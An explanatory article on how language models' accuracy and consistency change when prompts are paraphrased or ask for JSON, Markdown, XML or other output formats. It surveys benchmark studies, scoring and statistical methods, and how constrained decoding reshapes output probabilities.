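# Robustness of language models to output-format changes and to paraphrase

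## What counts as a format change, what counts as a paraphrase, and how is robustness to each measured?

Two people who want the same thing from a language model seldom word their requests the same way, and one may want prose to read while the other needs a notation that a program can load. Neither difference should affect whether the answer is right. Robustness is how little a model's results change when the request changes in a way that should not matter. Researchers measure it because the results often do change.

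Take the request "Find the cheapest flight to Oslo on Friday". Here it is reworded, and then with a required notation for the answer:

| Request | A correct answer |
|---|---|
| Find the cheapest flight to Oslo on Friday. | Any wording that names flight XY 123 |
| Which Friday flight to Oslo costs least? | Any wording that names flight XY 123 |
| Find the cheapest flight to Oslo on Friday. Answer in plain text. | XY 123, 89 euros |
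| Find the cheapest flight to Oslo on Friday. Answer in Markdown. | `**Flight:** XY 123, **Price:** 89 euros` |
| Find the cheapest flight to Oslo on Friday. Answer in JSON. | `{"flight": "XY 123", "price_eur": 89}` |

The second row is a paraphrase of the first. A paraphrase rewords a request but keeps its meaning, its constraints and the output format it asks for. The last three rows keep the wording and change the output format, the notation the model must use for its answer. Markdown marks headings and bold type with symbols such as asterisks. JSON stores values under named fields, and a JSON request often comes with a schema, which formally specifies the required fields and the type of value each takes.

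The usual baseline is a free-form answer, which is one given when the prompt doesn't request a format. A free-form answer can still contain formatting. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that one model opened its free-form answers to logic puzzles with a Markdown table.

### The layout of the prompt is a separate variable

Input layout is how the prompt itself is arranged, such as its headings and separators or its packaging as a JSON object. It is easy to confuse with the format of the answer. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) varied the input layout and tried to keep everything else the same. They gave four of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models the same content in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML (an indented notation for lists and fields). Every prompt included an instruction about the output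 format, which stayed the same across layouts. For example, when the task was to find names in financial documents, both the JSON and plain-text prompts specified a comma-separated list in square brackets.

The figures are dated, since the models are from 2023, but they show why the distinction matters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, one GPT-3.5 model scored 59.7% with JSON prompts and 50.0% with Markdown prompts. The newer of the two GPT-4 models did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2% compared with 73.9% for JSON. Both conditions requested the same output format, so this seven-point gap isn't evidence that writing JSON lowers GPT-4's score.

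The YAML prompt that He and colleagues print lacks the plain-text prompt's sample answer and its instruction for documents without any names. One GPT-3.5 model scored 24.6% on that task with YAML and 37.2% with plain text. The missing content may account for some of the gap, although both GPT-4 models did best with YAML. Prompt layout can also change the kind of output a model gives. The older GPT-4 model scored 76.2% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, with plain-text prompts and 21.95% with JSON prompts. He and colleagues found that with JSON it mostly wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without producing any code.

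### Borderline cases

Changing "Return only a valid JSON object" to "Output only JSON" is a paraphrase by the definition above, because the required format stays the same. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, also treat it as one. They define an instruction-preserving paraphrase as one that changes only wording or order and keeps the task, output schema, constraints and meaning. However, their paraphrases reword the task and the format instruction together, and also change some headings. If fewer outputs parse afterwards, we can't tell which change is responsible without a test that rewords one part at a time.

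Renaming a JSON key, say from `price_eur` to `lowest_fare_eur`, changes a word but leaves the notation alone. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that a model writes the key before the value, so the words of the key become part of the text from which it generates the value. The paper's experiment can keep the order, number and types of the fields fixed, and it maps every version back to one common object before scoring. This mapping makes the new key in effect a paraphrase in the schema. Without it, a booking program that looks for `price_eur` will fail, and the renamed key amounts to a different requirement.

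Turning a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one is harder to defend as a format change, although some papers describe it that way, because the options provide information and let a model eliminate bad answers or guess. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that when 11 models answered the same graduate-level science questions without the options, mean accuracy fell from 66% to 51% on the subset of questions that a panel of language-model judges had fully graded. On news questions, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports average gaps of about 11 to 21 points, depending on the model. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the ranking of models also changes.

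Some multiple-choice questions have no determinate answer without their options, so *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) converts to open-ended form only those that a reader could answer from the question text alone. Even for these questions, removing the options makes the task harder, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the model is fragile. It is best to count the conversion as a change of task and leave it out of any estimate of robustness to format.

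### Compliance and accuracy

Format compliance is whether the output parses and follows the requested structure, even if the answer is wrong. Content accuracy is whether the answer is right once a person or program has extracted it from the output, whatever the format. For example, a model asked for JSON fails on accuracy if it returns a well-formed object that names the wrong flight, and on compliance if it names the right flight in an ordinary sentence.

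Compliance comes in degrees, so a "compliance rate" can mean several things. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes checking first whether the output is valid JSON and then whether it conforms to the schema. Maiti and Chowdhury report the share of outputs that contain a JSON object anywhere, the share that consist only of JSON, and the share whose fields meet every stated constraint, such as word limits and verbatim quotation. For Falcon3-7B on their original prompt, these rates were 96.8%, 0% and 34.8%.

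To measure accuracy on nested output, a scorer has to check each value together with its position. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) examines JSON that passes syntax checks and keeps every value, yet puts records in the wrong place. In a search covering two cities, for example, the Oslo fare of 89 might appear under Bergen. A parser would accept this, and so would a scorer that only looked for 89 somewhere in the output.

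How much a format request appears to lower accuracy depends on how the scorer treats correct answers in outputs that break the format. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in free form. When asked for JSON, it produces 90 outputs that parse, 70 of them correct, and 10 that do not parse, 5 of which still contain the correct answer. Strict scoring counts only correct answers in outputs that parse, so the model scores 70, a loss of 10 points. Lenient scoring counts correct answers in any output, so it scores 75, a loss of 5. Half of the loss under strict scoring therefore comes from failures to follow the format. Strict scoring is appropriate when a system discards whatever it cannot parse, while lenient scoring is better for testing whether the format request made the model's answers worse.

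Lenient scoring depends on how reliably the scorer finds the answer in the output. Lee and colleagues parse each output and use pattern matching if parsing fails. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, their extractor repeatedly missed correct answers inside markup, so they replaced it with a language model that judged whether two expressions were equivalent. The average loss they attributed to format fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, which means the scorer had caused about a third of the apparent loss. Studies of reworded prompts run the same risk, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses a language-model judge for this reason.

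Under lenient scoring, format compliance can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. When Lee and colleagues added constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the required grammar, valid outputs rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

### The formulas

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as a difference in performance, which for questions with right answers is

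$$\text{format tax} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{free-form}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{required format}}.$$

A positive value means the format lowers accuracy. In the example, the tax is 5 points with lenient scoring. The formula has no exact counterpart for paraphrase, because no wording of a request serves as a baseline the way the free-form answer does for formats, so wordings can only be compared with each other.

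The tax is also a net figure, and it conceals how many individual answers changed. To see those, one has to match the results question by question. Suppose the lenient results in the example pair up like this:

| | Right in JSON | Wrong in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Right in free form | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong in free form | 5 | 15 |

Let *b* be the number of answers that went from right to wrong (10), *c* the number that went from wrong to right (5), and *N* the number of questions. The flip rate is the share of items that the model answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it:

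$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b}{N} = 10\%.$$

Published flip rates do not all use this denominator, so the same results can yield three different numbers. Lee and colleagues divide by the number of questions the model answered correctly in free form, which here gives 10/80, or 12.5%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use (*b* + *c*)/*N*, which counts changes in both directions and gives 15%.

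Agreement ignores the answer key and asks whether two versions of a prompt, *P* and *Q*, lead to the same answer:

$$\text{agreement}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[A_P(x_i) = A_Q(x_i)\right],$$

where *A* is the model's answer to question *x* and the bracket counts 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise. If each question has one right answer, agreement in the example lies between 70% and 85%, depending on how many of the 15 questions that were wrong both times drew the same wrong answer.

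He and colleagues call this measure consistency, and they report that only 16% of GPT-3.5's responses on MMLU were identical between Markdown and JSON prompts. Two random guessers would agree on 25% of four-option questions, so the 16% figure suggests that the comparison picked up differences in the text of the responses as well as in the chosen option. This is a good reason to extract the answer before computing agreement.

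### Noise, and McNemar's test

Results can change even when the prompt does not, although all of these measures assume otherwise. Many systems sample each token at random, and a parameter called temperature sets the degree of randomness. Temperature 0 should remove this randomness, but rounding errors still vary with the hardware and with the batch in which a request runs. Kübler and colleagues ran the identical command twice on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found that 1.3% of its scores flipped, although overall accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. But *M-GATE* (2026) cites repeated runs at nominally fixed settings in which accuracy differed by a few points, most of all for reasoning models.

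The effect is far larger with sampling switched on. At a temperature of 0.3, the same Llama model flipped about 20% of its scores per run on a large multiple-choice test. *The Format Tax* reports a flip rate of 24.1% without constrained decoding. An unknown part of that would probably have appeared with no format request at all, because Lee and colleagues sampled one answer per question at temperature 1 and report no repeat of the free-form condition. One can't simply subtract the Llama figure, because it comes from another model and counts flips in both directions. The format tax itself is less affected, because it is a difference of averages, in which random flips in opposite directions tend to cancel.

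The remedy is to run the unchanged prompt several times and compute exactly the same measure between those runs. Maiti and Chowdhury ran their original prompt three times, and Llama-3-8B gave the same label in all three runs for 87.8% of inputs. Its labels for the original prompt and one paraphrase agreed for 93.9%. The higher figure does not mean that rewording made the model steadier, because three outputs are less likely to all match than two. A fair baseline would compare the original runs in pairs.

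Whether a difference in accuracy could be chance is a separate matter, and McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, addresses it. The test discards every question on which the two conditions had the same result, since those cannot show which condition is better. If the format made no difference to accuracy, the remaining questions should split evenly between losses and gains, like tosses of a fair coin. The statistic is

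$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For the lenient results above it is 25/15, or about 1.7, so a 5-point loss on 100 questions is weak evidence of anything. The same proportions on 1,000 questions would give 16.7, which is very strong evidence. With few disagreements it is better to compute the coin-toss probability exactly, as Kübler and colleagues do: 10 or more losses out of 15 would occur about 15% of the time.

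The scoring rule can also change the test result for the same outputs. If the five right answers in broken JSON are to questions the model also got right in free form, strict scoring counts them as losses. Then *b* is 15, *c* is still 5, and the statistic rises to 5.0, which passes the usual threshold.

Pairing makes a comparison much more precise, and averaging over repeated runs makes it more precise still. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for the 164 problems of HumanEval. For two models with accuracy near 50%, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 points in a paired one that also averages over repeated answers. Wang compares models, but the same calculation applies to two prompts given to one model.

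The test misses changes that cancel out, which matters more for paraphrases than for formats. If a rewording breaks 20 answers and repairs 20 others, the statistic is zero, even though a user who chose that wording would get a different result on 40 questions. Detecting this requires measuring agreement between the two sets of answers, or counting the answers that flip, and comparing the result with repeated runs of the original prompt.

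## Do JSON, Markdown and plain-text answers lose accuracy together?

In experiments, a model's accuracy loss in one format is only loosely related to its loss in another. Small models lose some accuracy in most formats, but the size of the loss varies a lot, and one format can raise accuracy where another lowers it.

The debate began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K test), two kinds of puzzle and several classification tasks. The models had to answer in ordinary text, JSON, YAML or XML, which encloses each value in named tags such as `<price>89</price>`. Requiring a structured format mostly lowered scores on the reasoning tasks but raised some classification scores. No format was consistently best. With a schema in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74% on GSM8K in YAML, close to its 76% in text, but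 only 49% in JSON and 45% in XML. Claude 3 Haiku scored about 80% in both XML and YAML but 23% in JSON. However, 60% of Haiku's JSON outputs failed to parse, so its low score was probably due mostly to invalid JSON.

In November 2024 .txt, which develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published a reply, *Say What You Mean*. Its author, Kurt, pointed out that one of the prompts behind the poor JSON scores included the instruction to "use the tool" but did not mention JSON or name any fields. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with constrained JSON than without it on all three reasoning tasks, for example 77% against 73% at joining the last letters of four names. The company sells structured generation, so an independent check was welcome.

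Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that on two of the tasks Kurt's "unstructured" prompts also contained examples in JSON. On those tasks Kurt had therefore compared JSON with and without constrained decoding, which reveals little about whether asking for JSON lowers accuracy. Castillo wrote plain-text prompts for the baseline and still found no meaningful loss for Llama-3-8B. But on a puzzle about tracking objects through a series of swaps, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in plain text and between 80% and 90% in JSON, depending on how Castillo obtained the JSON. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap grew to more than 20 points. Some of the original evidence therefore came from bad prompts, but better prompts did not remove the loss in every case.

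### A larger test with four formats

Lee and colleagues tested many more combinations. They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four closed models, available only as online services. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use to typeset papers. Each format had a place for the reasoning followed by a place for the answer, such as two fields in JSON or two headings in Markdown.

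Three of the tests measured reasoning. MATH-500 contains the competition mathematics questions that caused the scoring problems described earlier, GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and ZebraLogic consists of puzzles in which clues determine who has what. For each format, Lee and colleagues wrote one prompt with the formal grammar, one with two worked examples, and one with both. They ran each prompt with and without constrained decoding and scored the answers leniently.

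For the open-weight models, this gives 144 combinations of model, test, format and decoding method. McNemar's test found a significant loss in 72 of them and a significant gain in 4. At a 5% threshold, one would expect three or four significant gains by chance if no format had any effect, so the 4 gains are weak evidence that a format can help. The 72 losses are far too many to be chance. Of these, 40 were on MATH-500, 26 on ZebraLogic and 6 on GPQA. GPQA has fewer than half as many questions, so McNemar's test is less likely to detect a loss there. The average loss in JSON without constrained decoding was about as large on GPQA (6.9 points) as on MATH-500 (6.6).

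Lee and colleagues also had five models write essays and other open-ended pieces in LaTeX, and a language-model judge rated the quality. Quality fell in nearly every comparison. The markup itself might have lowered the ratings, so the researchers removed it and had the judge rate the remaining prose, but the scores barely changed. They did not run the writing test in JSON or Markdown, so the comparison between those two formats relies on the reasoning tests.

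### JSON beside Markdown

The table below gives the change in accuracy from the free-form answer, in percentage points, as Lee and colleagues report it. Each figure is an average over the three prompts, without constrained decoding.

| Model | GPQA, JSON | GPQA, Markdown | MATH-500, JSON | MATH-500, Markdown | ZebraLogic, JSON | ZebraLogic, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-32b | −7.1 | −3.7 | −6.8 | −4.2 | −6.6 | −5.8 |
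| qwen3-8b | −7.6 | −4.0 | −9.1 | −4.3 | −8.3 | −7.4 |
| olmo3.1-32b | −4.7 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −4.3 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| olmo3-7b | −8.4 | −0.3 | −6.3 | −2.0 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| smollm3-3b | +0.3 | +2.9 | −11.9 | −1.4 | −6.1 | −6.0 |
| nemotron3-nano | −14.1 | −5.9 | −1.0 | −1.7 | +8.4 | −6.7 |

JSON and Markdown sometimes change a model's accuracy by similar amounts, as with both Qwen models on ZebraLogic, but in other cases the changes are far apart. On MATH-500, smollm3-3b lost 11.9 points in JSON and 1.4 in Markdown. On ZebraLogic, nemotron3-nano gained 8.4 points in JSON and lost 6.7 in Markdown.

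A correlation coefficient summarises how far the two columns of changes move together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Lee and colleagues do not calculate one, but their 18 pairs are enough to do so. With *x* for the change in JSON, which averages −5.1, and *y* for the change in Markdown, which averages −2.9,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{76.4}{\sqrt{495.7 \times 157.9}} \approx 0.27.$$

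The JSON-Markdown correlation is weak and depends heavily on one pair, nemotron3-nano on ZebraLogic. Without that pair, it rises to 0.63. The JSON-XML correlation is 0.40 across all 18 pairs, but leaving out the same pair lowers it to 0.15. Even if the 18 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the JSON-Markdown correlation would run from about −0.2 to 0.7. They aren't, because they come from only six models. These data are not enough to tell whether the JSON and Markdown losses are strongly related or unrelated.

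There is another problem with the calculation, which is that both changes subtract the same free-form score. Suppose a model happens to be lucky in its free-form run and scores three points higher than it usually would. Its JSON and Markdown results will then both look three points worse, although neither format did anything. If *J*, *M* and *F* are the scores in JSON, Markdown and free form, and each contains independent random error with variance σ², then

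$$\operatorname{Var}(J-F) = \operatorname{Var}(M-F) = 2\sigma^2, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(J-F,\,M-F) = \sigma^2.$$

The JSON and Markdown losses are both measured against the same free-form score, which tends to make them look more closely related than they are. Their correlation would be 0.5 even if no format had any effect on any model. In this experiment it would be closer to 0.75, because each format score averages three prompts and so has less random error than the single free-form score. A correlation of 0.27 therefore does not show that JSON and Markdown share a weakness.

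Comparing JSON with Markdown directly avoids the problem, because the baseline cancels. Markdown scored higher in 15 of the 18 pairs, and its average lead across all 18 was 2.2 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the formats have no consistent ranking, which is right across all four, since each has the lowest score for at least one model on one test. But JSON does tend to score lowest on some tasks. It has the lowest score in 10 of the 12 pairs on GPQA and MATH-500, sometimes by a tiny margin, and in none of the 6 on ZebraLogic.

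*Mind the Gap* (2026) found the same tendency on a very different task, in which four models had to identify the constraints on an edit to the text in an image. The prompts differed only in format. Markdown answers scored 0.588 and free-form answers 0.584, while JSON answers scored about 0.04 below free form. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 did best in Markdown, but GPT-4o did best in free form.

The effect of a format also depends on how the prompt describes it, and averages hide this. In *The Format Tax*, smollm3-3b lost only 4.0 points on MATH-500 when the prompt taught JSON through examples alone, but 15.0 when it showed only the schema and 16.6 with both. With XML on the same test, nemotron3-nano's score changed by −1.4 points with the grammar alone, −44.9 with examples alone and +3.7 with both. The average, −14.2, is not close to any of these. Before attributing a loss to JSON or XML itself,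 one should check that it appears with more than one prompt. On ZebraLogic, nemotron3-nano gained with JSON and lost with Markdown under all three prompts, so that contrast passes the check.

### Free-form answers fail too

A poor free-form score can make a format look harmless or even helpful. For example, olmo3.1-32b appeared to gain accuracy from required formats on ZebraLogic, but 16% of its free-form responses were low-effort guesses with no reasoning, whereas the required formats had a reasoning section that the model had to fill. When Lee and colleagues excluded these guesses, three of the model's four apparent gains disappeared or became losses.

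Whether to leave out the guesses depends on the purpose. They make it harder to test whether formatting interferes with reasoning. But olmo3.1-32b does guess about one time in six when someone sends it a puzzle without asking for a format, so asking for JSON might improve its answers.

The 8.4-point gain of nemotron3-nano has a similar explanation. According to Lee and colleagues, the model started its free-form answers by filling in a Markdown table before it had worked through the clues, and early mistakes then spread to the rest of the answer. The JSON reasoning field made it work through the clues in order. So the "plain" baseline already contained harmful formatting, and the JSON score looks good partly by comparison. On GPQA, smollm3-3b scored 22.9% in free form, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so a format could hardly lower its accuracy further.

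To measure how well plain text works as an output format, researchers have to require it and score it alongside other formats. Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026) did this in *Lost in Formatting* for information extraction, the task of finding and labelling particular items in a text. They compared plain-text sentences, such as "'Alice' is an entity of type 'PER'", with JSON, tuples, XML tags placed in the original text, and two formats that label every word. They trained eight open-weight models separately on each format.

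The scores here are F1, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of true items that the model found. On ACE2005, where models identify events in news and other texts, plain text had the lowest F1 of all six formats for seven of the eight models. With the largest Qwen model, plain text scored 64, JSON scored 72, and one of the word-by-word formats scored 76. But on NounAtlas, where models label the roles that phrases play around a noun, plain text beat JSON for seven of the eight models.

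The plain-text results on a third dataset, BC5CDR, look like a mistake, because each of the eight models has a printed plain-text score that is exactly the average of its JSON and tuple scores. It is better to ignore that column.

### The formats that models break most often

Format compliance varies between formats as well, and it doesn't follow accuracy. Without constrained decoding, the open-weight models tested by Lee and colleagues produced these results on the three reasoning tests:

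| Format | Valid outputs | Accuracy, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 65.0% | 56.4% |
| XML | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| LaTeX | 50.5% | 56.8% |
| Markdown | 46.5% | 58.6% |

Free-form accuracy was 61.5%. JSON had the most valid outputs but the lowest accuracy, while Markdown had the fewest valid outputs but the highest accuracy. An appendix describes validity without constrained decoding as high for most models, but three of the six models followed the required format in about 40% of cases or fewer.

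Under strict scoring, Markdown accuracy could be at most 46.5%, a loss of at least 15 points, compared with a loss of 2.9 points under lenient scoring. The strict scoring may be a little too harsh, because the experiment's Markdown grammar required the headings "Reasoning" and "Answer" and rejected any other line beginning with two hash signs. A model that added a subheading to its reasoning would break the grammar, even though any program that displays Markdown would show the answer properly.

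*LatentMD* (2026) examines a failure in which a model loses track of where a block of text ends. Markdown uses the same marks to open and close a code block, and Python uses triple quotation marks to open and close a long string. A model that writes these marks inside the text closes the block too early. In one condition, small models produced valid Python 97.8% of the time, while large and commercial models did so only 31.7% of the time, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0%. All nine models produced valid JSON in every case. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that JSON's opening and closing brackets differ. At least for this failure, a model's reliability in JSON does not predict its reliability in Markdown.

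### Newer and larger models

The closed models that Lee and colleagues tested gave different results. The oldest, gpt-5-nano, lost 5.2 points on average without constrained decoding, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano gained 1.2 to 2.5 points. Most of the gain came from ZebraLogic, where gpt-5.4-nano scored 13.5 points higher in JSON and 7.9 higher in Markdown than in free form. To check for scoring errors, Lee and colleagues took two models and read, for each, 100 of the answers that were wrong in free form but right in a specified format. Most of the free-form failures were mistakes in reasoning.

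Yet gpt-5.4-nano also showed the largest difference between formats in the experiment. With constrained decoding, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 2.2 points in JSON but fell by 8.9 points in Markdown and 59.4 in XML. In XML, it often wrote a placeholder instead of the answer, such as a promise to solve the problem. With the same XML prompt and constraint, the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7%, while gpt-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on structured output mainly in JSON. If so, training can prevent accuracy loss in one format without preventing it in others.

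*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a much worse result for Haiku 4.5, mainly because it limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. On 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection, Haiku's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5% in JSON and to 58.7% in XML. The limit cut off 49% of the JSON responses, and raising it to 8,192 tokens shrank the loss in JSON to 4.7 points. Fan's schema was also much longer than the two-field schema in *The Format Tax*, which used the 8,192-token limit as well. With a light schema containing one reasoning field, Haiku lost no accuracy even under the 2,048-token limit.

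Fan's results suggest that JSON and XML answers lose accuracy together. GPT-4o lost 12.2 points in JSON and 13.2 in XML, and GPT-4o-mini lost 28.0 in both. Both formats required the same fields, so the long schema may cause much of the loss in both. Fan did not test Markdown.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in free form, JSON and XML, which Fan takes as evidence that stronger models can follow a required format without losing accuracy. That conclusion needs some caution because, when Fan later repeated the run with the long JSON schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the same experiment's original batch. Its results in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, but it is hard to see why such a change would affect only the long schema, and a real loss of accuracy from the format would produce the same pattern of scores.

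The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in Fan's experiments, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it answered 133 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination in JSON. With JSON, it missed 10 problems it had otherwise solved and solved 3 it had otherwise missed. If the format had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that JSON reduces the model's accuracy.

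Large models show smaller differences between formats on extraction tasks. *LitXBench* (2026) asked models to extract experimental details from scientific papers, either as JSON or as program code. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.72 in both formats, GPT-5.2 had 0.69 in JSON and 0.73 in code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.76 and 0.77. The paper describes these differences as insignificant, but the models needed about two attempts in JSON and one and a half in code to reach these scores. None of these tests includes the flagship models of late 2026, and the effect varies too much between models to safely assume their results.

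### Slot filling and entity recognition

Among smaller open-weight models, the output format can affect extraction scores more than reasoning scores. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such models on slot filling and entity recognition. Slot filling means pulling details out of a request, such as "Oslo" as the destination. Entity recognition means finding and labelling names in a text. Across seven benchmarks, they asked for answers in JSON, XML or simple key-value pairs. Switching between formats changed F1 by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and dataset. No format suited every case, so they recommend using a small sample of labelled examples to choose one for each model and dataset.

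Ravikumar and colleagues found swings of similar size, and their results suggest a cause. On BC5CDR, a set of biomedical abstracts with about 19 entities each, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66 in JSON and 90 in one of the formats that label every word. In JSON the model lists only the entities, and it can skip some or repeat one until it reaches the length limit. Labelling every word takes it through the whole text. On PHEE, where a typical sample contains a single short item, the advantage of labelling every word disappeared, and the list formats did slightly better for most models.

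Formats can therefore encode the same information but require the model to do different work. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compared five formats, three of them based on JSON. On texts without nested entities, two of the JSON variants scored about 91, just below the formats that mark entities inside the text. The third scored 53.9. The paper attributes the sharp drop partly to making the model calculate each entity's exact character position, a kind of counting that language models do badly. It would be misleading to attribute the drop to JSON notation, since the other two variants also used it.

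Training can remove some of these differences. In *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, Long and colleagues (2025) measured how much ChatGPT's scores varied across different ways of wrapping an answer in special marks. Better prompts and training on synthetic examples of the formats reduced the variance from 235.33 to 0.71, which lowered the standard deviation from about 15 percentage points to less than 1.

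### When many answers are right

An output format can also change which answer a model gives to a question that has no wrong answer. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) used 31 short prompts that asked models to name things such as a tree, a city or a colour. The models replied either with a single plain word or in one of five formats. They included models from mid-2026, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Parikh calculated the surprisal of each answer, which measures in bits how unlikely the answer is given what the other 43 models said. Lower surprisal means that the models agree more.

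Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain replies to 1.58 in JSON. With the prompt "Pick a word", the share of replies that were "serendipity" rose from 41% in plain text to 64% in JSON. Usually the most common answer became more common, but some models switched to an answer they otherwise avoided. For example, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as its colour in plain replies but always did in JSON. The effect varied across models, and only 6 of the 44 individually showed a statistically significant change.

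XML narrowed the answers about as much as JSON did, but YAML and CSV (comma-separated values) had no significant effect across all the prompts, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the replies slightly more varied. Parikh suggests that companies train models heavily to answer in JSON and XML when they call tools, and that models learn to give more conventional answers in those formats. The experiment can't confirm this because it measured only outputs. Enforcing the JSON schema with the providers' structured-output settings reduced surprisal by only another 0.03 bits, so asking for JSON accounts for nearly all of the narrowing.

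Less variety does no harm on questions with one right answer, and accuracy scores don't measure it. Variety matters when a program requests suggestions. A travel assistant that requests destinations in JSON may keep proposing the same few cities, even though the same model would offer a wider choice in conversation. Parikh used only one sentence to request each format, so some of the difference between formats could come from the wording of those sentences.

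## Why does asking for a format lower accuracy?

Researchers have investigated two possible causes of the lower accuracy. Asking for JSON in the prompt may change how a model works through a problem. Constrained decoding, which many services use to guarantee the format, may then stop the model from writing what it otherwise would. For most open-weight models, most of the loss appears when the prompt asks for JSON, even without constrained decoding, but in a few experiments constrained decoding accounts for nearly all of it.

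### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the system picks one. Constrained decoding adds a parser. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), the parser takes the grammar and the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The decoder picks only from these tokens, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

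Suppose a model has written `{"flight": "XY 123", "price_eur": ` and the schema requires a number next. The probabilities might be:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `"` (opening a text value such as "89 euros") | 0.60 | 0 |
| `89` | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| `null` | 0.10 | 0 |
| `98` | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.30, so the decoder divides each by 0.30 to make them sum to 1. In general, if *p* is the model's distribution and *A* is the set of permitted tokens at step *t*, the masked distribution is

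$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \in A_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in A_t} p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

The permitted tokens keep their relative odds, so 89 is still four times as likely as 98.

### What masking does to whole answers

Masking preserves the relative odds of the allowed tokens at each step but can distort the odds of whole answers. Suppose a schema allows only two airlines, "Norse" and "SAS", and without the mask the model would answer Norwegian with probability 0.60, SAS with 0.35 and Norse with 0.05. If "Nor" is a single token, the mask permits it because it can lead to "Norse". The model writes "Nor" 65% of the time, and the mask then forces it to finish with "se". The model therefore answers Norse 65% of the time, although it originally gave SAS seven times the probability of Norse.

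To respect the model's preferences, one would sample from its distribution over all valid outputs:

$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\mathbf{1}[x' \text{ is valid}]}.$$

This gives SAS 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Its grammar accepts the string 00000 and all 16 five-digit binary strings that begin with 1, and the model assigns equal probability to every five-digit binary string. Each valid string should therefore have probability 1/17. Under masking, the model starts with 0 half the time and can then write only zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

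The exact correction would multiply each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, generating without constraints after that token, would complete a valid output. In the binary example, this chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which restores the odds of 1 to 16. For a realistic grammar, the exact correction takes too much computation. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) describe the usual choice as between severe distortion and excessive computation. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model to estimate the chance from the parser's state, which reduced the distortion by a factor of four to five on average.

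There is a limit to how much harm masking can do. The probability of a complete valid answer under masking is its original probability divided by the product of the *Z* values, none of which exceeds 1:

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge p(x).$$

Masking therefore never makes a valid answer less likely, and it can remove a correct answer only when the output would have broken the grammar. With the prompt unchanged, constrained decoding can lower lenient accuracy by at most the share of outputs that would otherwise have been invalid. If a model nearly always writes valid JSON, its lenient accuracy can fall very little.

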